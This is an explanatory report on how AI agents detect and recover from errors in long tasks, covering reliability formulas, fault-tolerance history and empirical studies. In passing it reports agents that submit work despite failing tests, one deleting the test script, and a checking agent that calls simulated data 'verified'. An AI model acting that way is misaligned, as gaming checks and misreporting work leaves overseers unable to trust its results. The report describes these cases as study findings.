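# Error detection and recovery in AI agents: how repair changes the odds of finishing a long task

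## Why a chain of steps multiplies the chances of failure

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model pursues a goal by running commands, editing files and opening web pages, using the results to pick its next action. Error detection and recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong during a task and fixing it before it ruins the task. This matters most in long tasks, because an agent that gets nearly every action right will still fail most of the time if the task has enough actions and a single wrong one can spoil it.

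For example, a researcher might give an agent a table of hospital admissions and ask for a model that predicts which patients will return within a month, along with an estimate of the model's accuracy on patients outside its training data. For this small machine learning project, the agent has to prepare the data, write the training code, train the model, evaluate it and report the result.

A run is one complete attempt at this task, from first action to last. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls a run an "episode". A run consists of steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns as one step. In the hospital task, for example, the model might in one step reason that some patients appear in the table more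 than once, run a command that counts them, and get back the number 412. The ordered record of all the steps is the run's trajectory. Across the 2,518 trajectories that Rahman and colleagues studied, the average length was 33 steps for tasks in a computer terminal, 28 for software repairs and 10 for analyses of biological data, and the longest trajectory had 200 steps.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them, returns the output, controls how much of the history the model sees, and often handles retries. Chen and colleagues treat the harness as separate from the agent, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. The wider definition suits the study of recovery better, because a harness that restores an earlier copy of the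 files or cuts an error message short changes what the model can repair.

### The serial model

Suppose the task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the result is right only if every step is. If the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of getting two right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p³, and for the whole run

P(success) = pⁿ.

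With p = 0.95 and n = 20, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With p = 0.99 and n = 69, it is about 50%. Reliability engineers have long applied the same rule, known as Lusser's law, to machines whose parts all have to work. The reliability of such a machine is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, so it is lower than that of the weakest part unless every other part is perfectly reliable. If the agent in the hospital task has a 98% chance of preparing the data correctly, 90% for the code, 95% for training, 92% for evaluation and 99% for the report, its chance of finishing correctly is 76%, although no single stage is below 90%.

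| Steps (n) | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 69 | 3% | 50% | 93% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

The table is easier to read in terms of the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) formalizes the serial model with the bound pⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). Here εn is the expected number of errors in a run of n steps, and for small ε the bound is very close to the true value. An agent that averages one error per run therefore succeeds a little over a third of the time, whether the run has 20 steps at a 5% error rate or 2,000 steps at 0.05%.

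The chance of finishing a task drops to one half at about 0.69/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step. That is between 13 and 14 steps when each step succeeds 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the task an agent can finish half the time about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that tests made of short tasks understate the value of a better model. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps.

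### What the formula takes for granted

The formula pⁿ rests on five conditions:

- The task has a fixed number of steps, and someone has settled what counts as one.
- The result depends on every step.
- Each step has the same chance of success.
- Steps succeed or fail independently.
- An error is final, so that nothing the agent does later can remove it.

The formula pⁿ assumes, for convenience, that every step has the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that this assumption fails for language models on long executions. When the chances differ, the probability of completing all n steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

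The per-step success rate p is meaningless without a definition of a step, because counting each pair of steps as one halves n and changes p to p², leaving the product the same. The number of steps in a recorded trajectory is also the wrong value for n, because it includes the steps the agent spent on its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. At p = 0.95, the formula gives 36% for twenty steps and under 2% for eighty, but the second figure wrongly treats the agent's repairs as new requirements of the task.

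If errors are final, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, even when the steps are not independent. Let pₜ be the chance that step t is right given that all the earlier steps were right. The product of these chances is exactly the chance of an error-free run. (The complement, 1 − pₜ, is the hazard rate, the chance of going wrong at step t given that nothing has gone wrong before it.) What the agent does after its first error doesn't affect the result, because the run has already failed.

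Dependence between steps makes p harder to measure. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. Part of that increase may arise only because hard tasks produce many errors and easy ones few, a confound that Wang and colleagues raise about most evidence of this sort. If the figure is right, though, an agent might err on 2% of steps after a correct step and 24% after a wrong one. Over long runs, about 2.6% of its steps would be wrong. Putting p = 0.974 into the formula gives a 59% chance of completing twenty steps without an error, but the true chance is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The formula's estimate is too low because the average error rate includes errors brought on by earlier ones.

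The remaining condition for pⁿ is that errors are final, and the rest of this report drops it. When the training script in the hospital task crashes on a misspelt column name, the agent reads the message, corrects the name and runs the script again. This takes two or three extra steps, whereas under pⁿ the whole run would count as failed. The section "How noticing and repairing errors changes the arithmetic" gives the algebra that replaces pⁿ. "How well recovery rates predict end-to-end success" covers the evidence on real agents, including the finding in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) that they complete long chains far more often than the product predicts.

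### Faults, errors and failures

When an agent can recover from errors, it helps to separate a mistake from its consequences. Computer engineers agreed on terms for this decades before language models, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

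In the hospital task, suppose the agent writes code that splits the table into training and test data by row when it should split by patient. That line of code is the fault. The fault is dormant until the code runs, and it becomes active when it produces an error, here a test file containing patients whose other admissions are in the training data. The model is then tested partly on patients it was trained on, so its measured accuracy is too high. The failure occurs when the agent reports that number to the researcher. Avižienis and colleagues add that the failure of one component acts as a fault in the larger system around it. Here, the researcher might pick this model over a better one because of the inflated figure.

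Many errors never cause a failure. The wrong part of the state may not affect the result, or a later operation may overwrite it. If the agent had built the bad split, dropped it for unrelated reasons and then split the data again by patient, the report would have been sound without any repair.

People who study agents use "error" more loosely, for wrong steps as well as wrong states. Rahman and colleagues label a step as an error when it meets three tests: the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it takes the task off every path that could still solve it. Two annotators looked for the first such step in each trajectory, and their agreement on where it lay was good but far from complete (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026),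 a study of 1,259 trajectories of agents operating websites and desktop programs, keeps the engineers' definition and marks the step at which the wrong state begins. Since one wrong step usually creates the wrong state, "error" can cover both without much harm. "Failure" is best used only for a task that ends unsolved.

### From the mistake to the finished task

Between the bad split and a correct report lie several events, and an agent can fall short at any of them.

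The error occurs when the splitting code runs, and it becomes observable when the agent receives information that conflicts with it. A crash would make it observable at once. The bad split causes no crash, warning or failing test, so it is a silent error, which Avižienis and colleagues would call latent until it is detected. Yet the agent has evidence of the error. It learned early on that 412 patients appear more than once, and 97% accuracy on a notoriously hard prediction ought to look odd.

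An agent can have evidence of an error without noticing it. Nobody can directly observe what a model has registered, so studies rely on its behaviour. Duan and colleagues count an error as recognised at the first step where the agent acknowledges it or tries to correct it. An agent's detection coverage, written c, is the share of errors it notices in time to act on them. The term comes from engineers, who define the coverage of a protective technique as the probability that it works, given that an error or fault has occurred.

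The next step is repair, an action that removes the error or its effects. For the bad split, this means making a new split, training again, and changing the line of code so that the next run of the script doesn't bring the overlap back. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish handling an error from handling the fault behind it, and count both as part of recovery. Agents often do only one of the two. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, agents typically responded to a detected problem with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, and the same loop then returned in another form. Some errors are irreversible, meaning that no later action within the agent's reach and budget can undo their effects. Overwriting the only copy of the admissions table is one example.

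Only after all this does the agent finish the task, and it may still make some other mistake on the way.

Duan and colleagues give a small example that shows how many steps an agent took to recognise and repair an error. The agent, which is looking up flights, selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8, so recognition took two steps and repair took three.

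The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined show large gaps between evidence of an error, its detection and its repair. In 68 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure surfaced. Something flagged a deviation in 29. No response fully removed the wrong state, although four removed part of it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent caught and repaired every error. The figures are therefore not recovery rates, but they show that evidence, detection and repair should be measured separately. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) makes the same separation in a test where agents resume work from states left by their own earlier failures, with no warning that anything is wrong. It scores explicit awareness of a problem separately from partial and full completion of the task.

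The stages do not always come in order. Of the 725 resolved errors that Duan and colleagues observed, 172 had no identifiable point at which the agent recognized the error. In their example, a shopping agent has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually picks the right product without ever diagnosing the loop.

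### Two meanings of "recovered"

Researchers use the word "recovered" for two different events, and a recovery rate is unreadable until one knows which.

Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered when the trajectory shows that the wrong state, or the obstacle it created, is gone, whether or not the agent went on to solve the task. Several failed attempts at a repair belong to the same error, but an error that comes back after a confirmed repair counts as a new one, and one run may contribute many errors. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* also tracks recovery by error, with a recovery status for each of about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs.

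Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake but still solves the task. They considered counting a return to correct steps as recovery, but rejected this because, in their view, only solving the task rescues the run. Under this definition, a run can recover at most once.

The same trajectory can score differently on the two measures. If the agent in the hospital task fixes its misspelt column name and then reports the inflated accuracy, it has recovered locally from the crash but not in outcome. The opposite happens when an agent never fixes an error, but the error is in a file that the result doesn't use.

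An agent's recovery rate per error can differ from its success rate per run. For example, if an agent makes three errors in each of ten runs and repairs 27 of the 30, its local recovery rate is 90%. Assuming any unrepaired error makes its run fail, seven runs succeed if the three unrepaired errors are in different runs, and nine succeed if all three are in the same run. With one error per run, the two rates would be equal, so the gap depends on how many errors a run contains and whether the unrepaired ones cluster.

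## How noticing and repairing errors changes the arithmetic

Suppose the agent checks each step before moving on, with detection coverage c. When it notices an error, it restores the state from before the step and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier failures. An error it misses stays in the work and spoils the result. These assumptions are optimistic for a language model, but they make it easy to see how much repair improves on pⁿ.

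### Retrying a step

If the agent may retry a step once, the step can end well in two ways. Either the agent gets it right the first time, with probability p, or it makes an error (1 − p), notices it (c) and gets the second attempt right (p). Adding the two gives

P(step succeeds) = p + (1 − p)cp.

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.988. Over twenty steps, the chance of finishing correctly rises from 36% to 79%.

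Now let the agent retry as often as it likes, and write s for the chance that the step ends well. After a noticed error the agent is back at the start of the step, so its chance from there is s again. Hence s = p + (1 − p)cs, and solving for s gives

s = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The denominator is the share of attempts that the agent accepts, which is the correct ones, p, plus the wrong ones it misses, (1 − p)(1 − c). Errors it notices don't count because the agent tries again, so s is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. The table applies both formulas to an agent with p = 0.95.

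| Detection coverage (c) | 20 steps, one retry per step | 20 steps, unlimited retries | 200 steps, unlimited retries | Steps at which success falls to 50%, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 0.6% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 81% | 12% | 66 |
| 0.95 | 91% | 95% | 59% | 264 |
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 100% | no limit |

When the agent notices 80% of its errors (c = 0.8), unlimited retries raise the chance of finishing the task by only two percentage points over a single retry. With one retry, 1.2% of steps end badly, 1.0% because the agent never noticed the error and 0.2% because the second attempt also failed. More retries can reduce only the 0.2%, so the number of retries matters much only when coverage is close to perfect.

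When errors are rare, the unlimited formula behaves like the serial model with a smaller error rate, ε(1 − c) instead of ε. The task length the agent can finish half the time grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c), which is five at 80% coverage and twenty at 95%. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% has the same effect as halving the rate at which the agent makes errors.

Coverage depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose half of an agent's errors cause crashes, like the misspelt column name in the hospital task, and half are silent, like the bad split. If the agent catches only the crashes, c is 0.5 and its chance of finishing a twenty-step task cannot exceed 59%, however many times it retries. Wang and colleagues cite a test with deliberately broken tools in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. With unlimited retries, the formula gives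 91% success over twenty steps at the higher level of coverage and 65% at the lower.

### False alarms

An agent can also reject a step that was fine. Let f be the share of correct steps that it wrongly rejects and redoes. Only p(1 − f) of its attempts are now both correct and accepted, so the unlimited formula becomes

s = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

False alarms don't change how often the agent errs, so the factor (1 − p) stays the same. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 10% lowers twenty-step success from 81% to 79%, and a rate of 50% lowers it to 66%. Success falls because every repeat of a correct step gives the agent another chance to make an error and miss it. Each step takes 1/(p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)) attempts on average, so twenty steps take about 21 attempts with no false alarms, 23 at a rate of 10% and 41 at 50%.

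If c equals f, the formula reduces to s = p, so an agent that rejects good and bad steps equally often gains nothing from checking, however strict it is. With a single retry, the chance of success is p + (1 − p)p(c − f), so the benefit is proportional to c − f. False alarms also do more damage when retries are limited, because an agent that rejects a correct step may have to keep whatever the next attempt produces. At c = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the chance of success over twenty steps is 77% with unlimited retries and 65% with a single retry.

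In the algebra, a false alarm only adds attempts. This understates the harm when the step acts on something outside the agent's own files. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may mistake the silence for an error and pay again. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which a naive retry after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

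### Errors that no retry can undo

Let u be the share of errors that are irreversible. The agent makes such an error on its first attempt at a step with probability (1 − p)u, so no amount of checking afterwards can lift that step above

1 − (1 − p)u.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and a tenth of its errors are irreversible (u = 0.1), repair can raise its success rate to at most 99.5% per step, which is 90% over twenty steps and 37% over two hundred. Even an agent with perfect detection and unlimited retries falls slightly short of this limit, because it can also make an irreversible error while retrying.

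Usually the agent will also miss some errors. If it is as likely to notice irreversible errors as any others, it successfully returns to the start of the step after a share c(1 − u) of errors, and c(1 − u) replaces c in the unlimited formula. At c = 0.8, twenty-step success falls from 81% to 75% if one in ten errors is irreversible.

The agent, or whoever built the harness, can partly control the value of u. If the admissions table has a backup, recovering from an overwrite takes only a few seconds of copying. A check before the action has the same effect, because it catches the error before there is anything to undo.

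### Errors that linger

In the retry formulas, the agent notices an error at once or never. The bad split in the hospital task might fit neither case. It could sit in the files for thirty steps, with the agent building on it, until an implausible accuracy figure reveals it. Wang and colleagues model such cases with a small Markov chain, in which a run moves between states with fixed probabilities at every step. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error but is still going and can still recover) or irreversibly failed.

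| Now | Next step: clean | Next step: contaminated | Next step: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a step introduces an error, r is the chance that a contaminated run recovers at a given step, and b is the chance that the contamination turns into failure. Recovery requires both noticing the error and repairing it, so an agent that notices a lingering error at 20% of steps and repairs it half of those times has r = 0.1.

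Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration. The table extends their calculation to more recovery rates and run lengths, and shows the share of runs that have not yet failed. The last column gives the share that are clean after 100 steps.

| Recovery rate (r) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps | Clean at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 5% |
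| 0.05 | 86% | 31% | 9% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 44% | 18% | 1.3% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 64% | 40% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 27% | 73% |

Over 20 steps, the recovery rate hardly matters. An agent that never repairs an error still survives 82% of the time, because an error takes 20 steps on average to end the run. Over 200 steps, the same agent almost always fails, while one with a recovery rate of r = 0.25 survives 40% of the time.

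A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails is b/(r + b). With b = 0.05, every error is eventually fatal when r = 0, half are when r = 0.05, and one in six are when r = 0.25. Errors arrive at rate q, so once r is well above q, the hazard rate settles near qb/(r + b) per step. The chance of surviving a long run depends on that rate compounded over hundreds of steps.

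Long-run survival in the model depends on q and b as well as r. Wang and colleagues conclude that r matters most, which is right for an agent that starts with almost no ability to recover. Starting from r = 0, halving the error rate q raises survival at 100 steps from 11% to 31%, the same as raising r to 0.05. Starting from r = 0.25, halving q gives 79% and doubling r gives 77%. But r has the most room to improve, because silent errors leave it close to zero.

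Survival is also a weak standard for research. A run that reaches its last step with the bad split still in place counts as a survivor in this model, but the researcher gets a wrong number. For this kind of error, b may be close to zero, because nothing visibly goes wrong before the report. With b = 0, no run fails along the way, and the share of clean runs settles at r/(q + r). With q = 0.03, that share is 89% for r = 0.25 and 25% for r = 0.01. The chance of a correct result therefore levels off as the task grows, instead of falling toward zero as pⁿ does, but the level is low for an agent that rarely finds its silent errors.

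### The same problem in machines and programs

Engineers worked out much of this for hardware and conventional software. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine can compute reliably if each of its components errs with probability ε at every operation. He began with a memory element that has to keep a single value. The chance that it still holds the right value after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ, which approaches ½ as s grows. The same happens to any long chain of operations unless something stops the errors from accumulating.

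His remedy was to run three copies of a network and take the majority output. If the copies err independently with probability η and the voting component errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three copies each err 5% of the time and a perfect voter takes the majority, the result is wrong 0.7% of the time. But the voting components also err, and if they do so more than one time in six, no such scheme can hold the error rate down. Von Neumann proved that if each operation errs less than 0.73% of the time, any network without loops can be turned into an equivalent one whose outputs stay below a fixed error rate, however long the chain of operations. The construction roughly triples the number of components for each operation in the chain, so by his count, a calculation 160 operations deep would need more components than the universe has electrons.

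He therefore proposed a second scheme, which he called multiplexing. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same message, and follows each computing stage with a "restoring organ" that pushes a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. The restoring organ corresponds to r in the three-state model, since it returns a slightly corrupted state to a clean one before more errors occur. Unlike an agent repairing its code, it doesn't have to identify the error, because the majority of wires outweighs it. The idea carries over to language models in some cases. Wang and colleagues cite a system that sustained a million-step task by splitting it into small pieces and combining local error detection with voting.

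In the late 1960s, engineers studying computers that replace a failed part with a spare began to treat detection as a separate quantity. *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (Bobbio, 1990), a survey, credits the pioneering work to a group at IBM that included Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, who wrote *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems* (1969). The group expressed the effect of the recovery strategy as one number, the coverage factor c, which they defined as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. If a part works with probability p and its spare is equally good, the pair works with probability p + (1 − p)cp, which has the same form as the retry formula.

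Coverage, as engineers use the term, is broader than the c used for agents here. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, divided it into detecting the fault, tracing it to the right part and recovering from it. Failure at any of these steps counts as a failure of coverage. For an agent, the equivalent is c multiplied by the chance that a repair works.

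Coverage mattered more than the number of spares. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, studied systems with two of every component, which in principle fail only after two faults, and showed that they can fail much sooner if even a few kinds of single fault bring them down. Bavuso reported that, in a model of a fault-tolerant aircraft computer, adding two memory modules to the existing eight made failure more likely. The model treated any second fault during recovery as fatal, and more modules meant more chances of a second fault. He noted that this assumption was deliberately cautious and that relaxing it would favour the extra modules.

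A spare copy of a faulty program doesn't help, because it has the same fault. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) proposes the recovery block to deal with errors that come from design mistakes. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, explains how it works. The programmer writes a main version of a piece of code, one or more alternative versions and an acceptance test. The computer runs the main version and applies the test. If the version crashes, runs out of time or fails the test, the computer restores every variable the version changed and runs the next alternative. If all the alternatives fail, the block counts as failed, and the larger block around it tries its own alternative.

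A recovery block implements the retry formula in a program, with the acceptance test supplying c. Nobody has to diagnose the error, because restoring the earlier state removes its effects. This works for a single process, but when several processes exchange information, rolling one back may force the others back too. Randell (2025) recalls in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the paper that introduced recovery blocks also named this problem the domino effect.

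An acceptance test can check a result without proving it correct. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program sorts a list of numbers, and the test checks that the output is in order and that its sum equals the sum of the input. This takes little computation, but a faulty program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass.

Melliar-Smith also analysed how reliable nested recovery blocks can be if errors are independent. As long as there are at least two alternatives, their number barely matters, and reliability depends on how often the tests miss errors. For an agent, this means one good retry helps nearly as much as many. If each block contains M smaller blocks, errors that slip through the smaller ones add up, so the tests have to miss fewer than one error in M to stop the total from growing with each level of nesting. For an agent that divides every task into ten subtasks, and those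 into ten more, the checks would have to catch over 90% of errors at each level.

### Where the formulas fail

Every formula so far assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But an agent that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose that a share m of its errors recur on every attempt at the step. Then even if the agent notices every error and can retry without limit, its chance of completing a step can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)m, which is the cap for irreversible errors with m in place of u. With p = 0.95 and half the errors recurring, the chance of completing twenty steps is at most about 60%, while the formula for unlimited retries gives 100%.

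Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that m is large. In 56 of the 95 failed runs they studied, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after returning to an earlier state. They also cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may arise because hard edits are more likely to fail. If a retry succeeds 57% of the time, though, one retry per step at c = 0.8 and p = 0.95 gives a 58% chance of completing twenty steps, rather than 79%.

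Melliar-Smith found the same problem in programs. He divided faults into random coding slips, which differ from one version of a program to the next, and systematic design errors, which affect every version and the acceptance test. Recovery blocks prevent most of the harm from slips but none from design errors. He expected testing to remove the slips first, leaving mostly design errors in a well-tested program. If better training likewise removes models' careless mistakes sooner than their misconceptions, simple retries will become less useful as models improve, even while p rises.

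The same correlation affects detection. An agent that split the hospital data by row because it never thought about repeat patients will check the split with the same gap. This is also why c has to describe the errors that an agent really makes, since errors that a researcher plants may be much easier for it to see.

Detection may also get worse as a run goes on. The three-state model holds r constant, so an agent is as likely to recover from an error after fifty steps as after one. In practice, the error may by then have spread into other files, and the agent may have summarised it as an established fact. Suppose a contaminated run also has a 10% chance of becoming unrecoverable at each step. With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the share of errors that become fatal rises from one in six to three in eight.

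It is unclear how fast this happens in real agents, because most of the evidence covers how often they err, not how often they notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps. They also cite a comparison, with the model and task held fixed, in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent error rate unrealistic, and pointed out that when a network feeds its outputs back into itself, one mistake can persist until another happens to reverse it.

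The formulas can also be too pessimistic, because they use averages for quantities that vary from task to task. Suppose an agent notices every error on half of its tasks and 60% of errors on the other half, for an average coverage of 80%. For tasks of 200 steps, the unlimited formula with c = 0.8 predicts 12% success. The agent would finish all of the first half and about 2% of the second, or 51% overall.

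## Whether agents notice their own mistakes

According to the retry formulas, an agent gains little from retries unless it notices its errors. How often it notices them depends mostly on what alerts it.

### Where a warning can come from

A crash or a failing test is the easiest warning for an agent to use, because the agent only has to read the message. These warnings cover only mistakes that break the program or that someone wrote a test for, and agents sometimes ignore the warnings they do get. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes coding agents that overlook failing tests and submit their work anyway, including one that deleted the test script while the errors remained.

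A contradiction between observations is harder to use as a sign of a mistake, because no step fails. In the hospital task, the agent would have to connect its count of repeat patients with its later split of the data by row. These steps may be far apart, and the harness may have cut the count from the history by the time the agent makes the split.

An agent can also review its own work, with or without being asked. This may catch a slip in the code, but an agent that never thought about repeat patients will probably not think of them on a second reading. A separate judge, usually another language model that reads the trajectory or the final answer, may notice what the agent missed. But it sees only what the harness passes to it, and it also raises false alarms.

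### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues measured how often agents notice mistakes in ordinary runs, and released their labels as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Of the 2,518 runs, 1,851 come from Terminal-Bench, where agents solve tasks by typing commands in a terminal; 565 come from SWE-bench and its variants, where they fix problems in real software projects; and 102 come from BixBench, where they analyze biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Two language models then read the agent's reasoning after that step and recorded whether it ever acknowledged the mistake, and whether an error message had prompted it to.

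About 1,120 runs contained a mistake, and agents solved the task in 30.5% of them. Agents noticed their first mistake in 61.5% of these runs. They caught it without any visible failure in only about one run in seven, so an error message must have alerted them in nearly half of the runs.

Error messages often arrive late and point to the wrong place. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes, and a false belief about the data produces no error message. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes, because many of them follow from an earlier error. An agent that corrects a command in response to a message may therefore keep the false belief that led to it. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct, so the last step gave no sign of the problem.

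The 61.5% figure is probably higher than detection coverage as defined here, because it includes mistakes that agents noticed too late to fix. It also mostly reflects terminal tasks, which made up almost three quarters of the runs. The agents in the software and terminal runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so newer ones may do better. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on detection and recovery "directional".

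In software repair, one of the two larger domains, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made one. In the terminal, the other large domain, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of those tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In a software project, a failing test exposes an error that the agent missed in its reasoning, and a passing test confirms the repair. A terminal prints many error messages but rarely checks whether the finished work is right. In the few science runs, agents tended to miss their mistakes and fail the task.

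This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the feedback while holding the tasks fixed, and terminal tasks may simply be harder to rescue. Comparing runs within each domain is more informative than pooling them. In the pooled data, agents that notice their mistakes appear to recover less often, because most of the noticing happens in the terminal, where recovery is less common. In software, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. This is slightly above the overall 72%, so the comparison must use a somewhat different set of runs. In the terminal, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not.

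The comparison rules out using the share of acknowledged mistakes as c in the retry formulas, but it doesn't show that detection is useless. A remark in the agent's reasoning may come too late or misidentify the cause, and agents may be more likely to notice the mistakes that do the most damage. A failing test can also lead an agent to the right repair even if the agent never describes the problem as its own mistake.

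### Evidence that agents had and did not use

An agent may miss an error because the run contained no sign of it, or because the agent overlooked the sign. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that overlooking the sign is common. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures by teams of agents that answer questions together. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure surfaced was about two thirds of the run, so the agents usually had time to find the faults.

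Sixty-eight runs (72%) contained evidence against the error, and in 32 of them the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

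The study's main weakness is that nobody checked whether human readers agree with its annotator, the language model Claude, when it judges that an agent had contradicting evidence and ignored it. Wang and colleagues did compare the step where Claude placed the origin of the fault with the decisive mistake that humans labelled in Who&When. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs, which supports Claude's account of where faults began. A reader who knows that a run failed will also notice contradicting evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of the run.

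Since the sample contains only failures, the rate for all runs must be lower than 88%. Outside interruptions also contributed to the failures. In just over half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those teams might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue.

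### Loud and quiet failures

Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting a known error and watching how the agent responds, a method engineers call fault injection. *AgentCheck* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, groups tool faults by how visible they are to the agent, from timeouts and refused permissions to stale data and empty results returned without an error message.

The test with deliberately broken tools in the previous section comes from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, over 1,920 trials. In most trials, the software between the agent and its tools injected one fault. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning the tool returned an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the quiet kind, the call succeeded but returned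 a wrong result, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item. A language model that did not know which fault had occurred judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a person's labels in 86% of cases.

Agents flagged loud faults in 91.3% of trials and quiet ones in 58.8%. They also flagged 26.8% of results from calls that had worked normally. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults call for different repairs, so the presence of an error message seems to matter more than its content.

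If agents also redo the 26.8% of correct steps that they question, the chance of completing twenty steps at p = 0.95 with unlimited retries falls from 91% to 88% at the loud level of coverage and from 65% to 56% at the quiet level. With a single retry, the chances are 68% and 49%, compared with 36% for an agent that never checks.

Three of the six models were reasoning variants, which generate long deliberation before they answer. They flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan reads this as a sign that deliberation helps with planning more than with checking. The lower flagging rate may also be a product of the measure, which counts only what the agent wrote in its message. A reasoning model could spot the fault while deliberating, change course and never mention it. An instruction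 to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it, where detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

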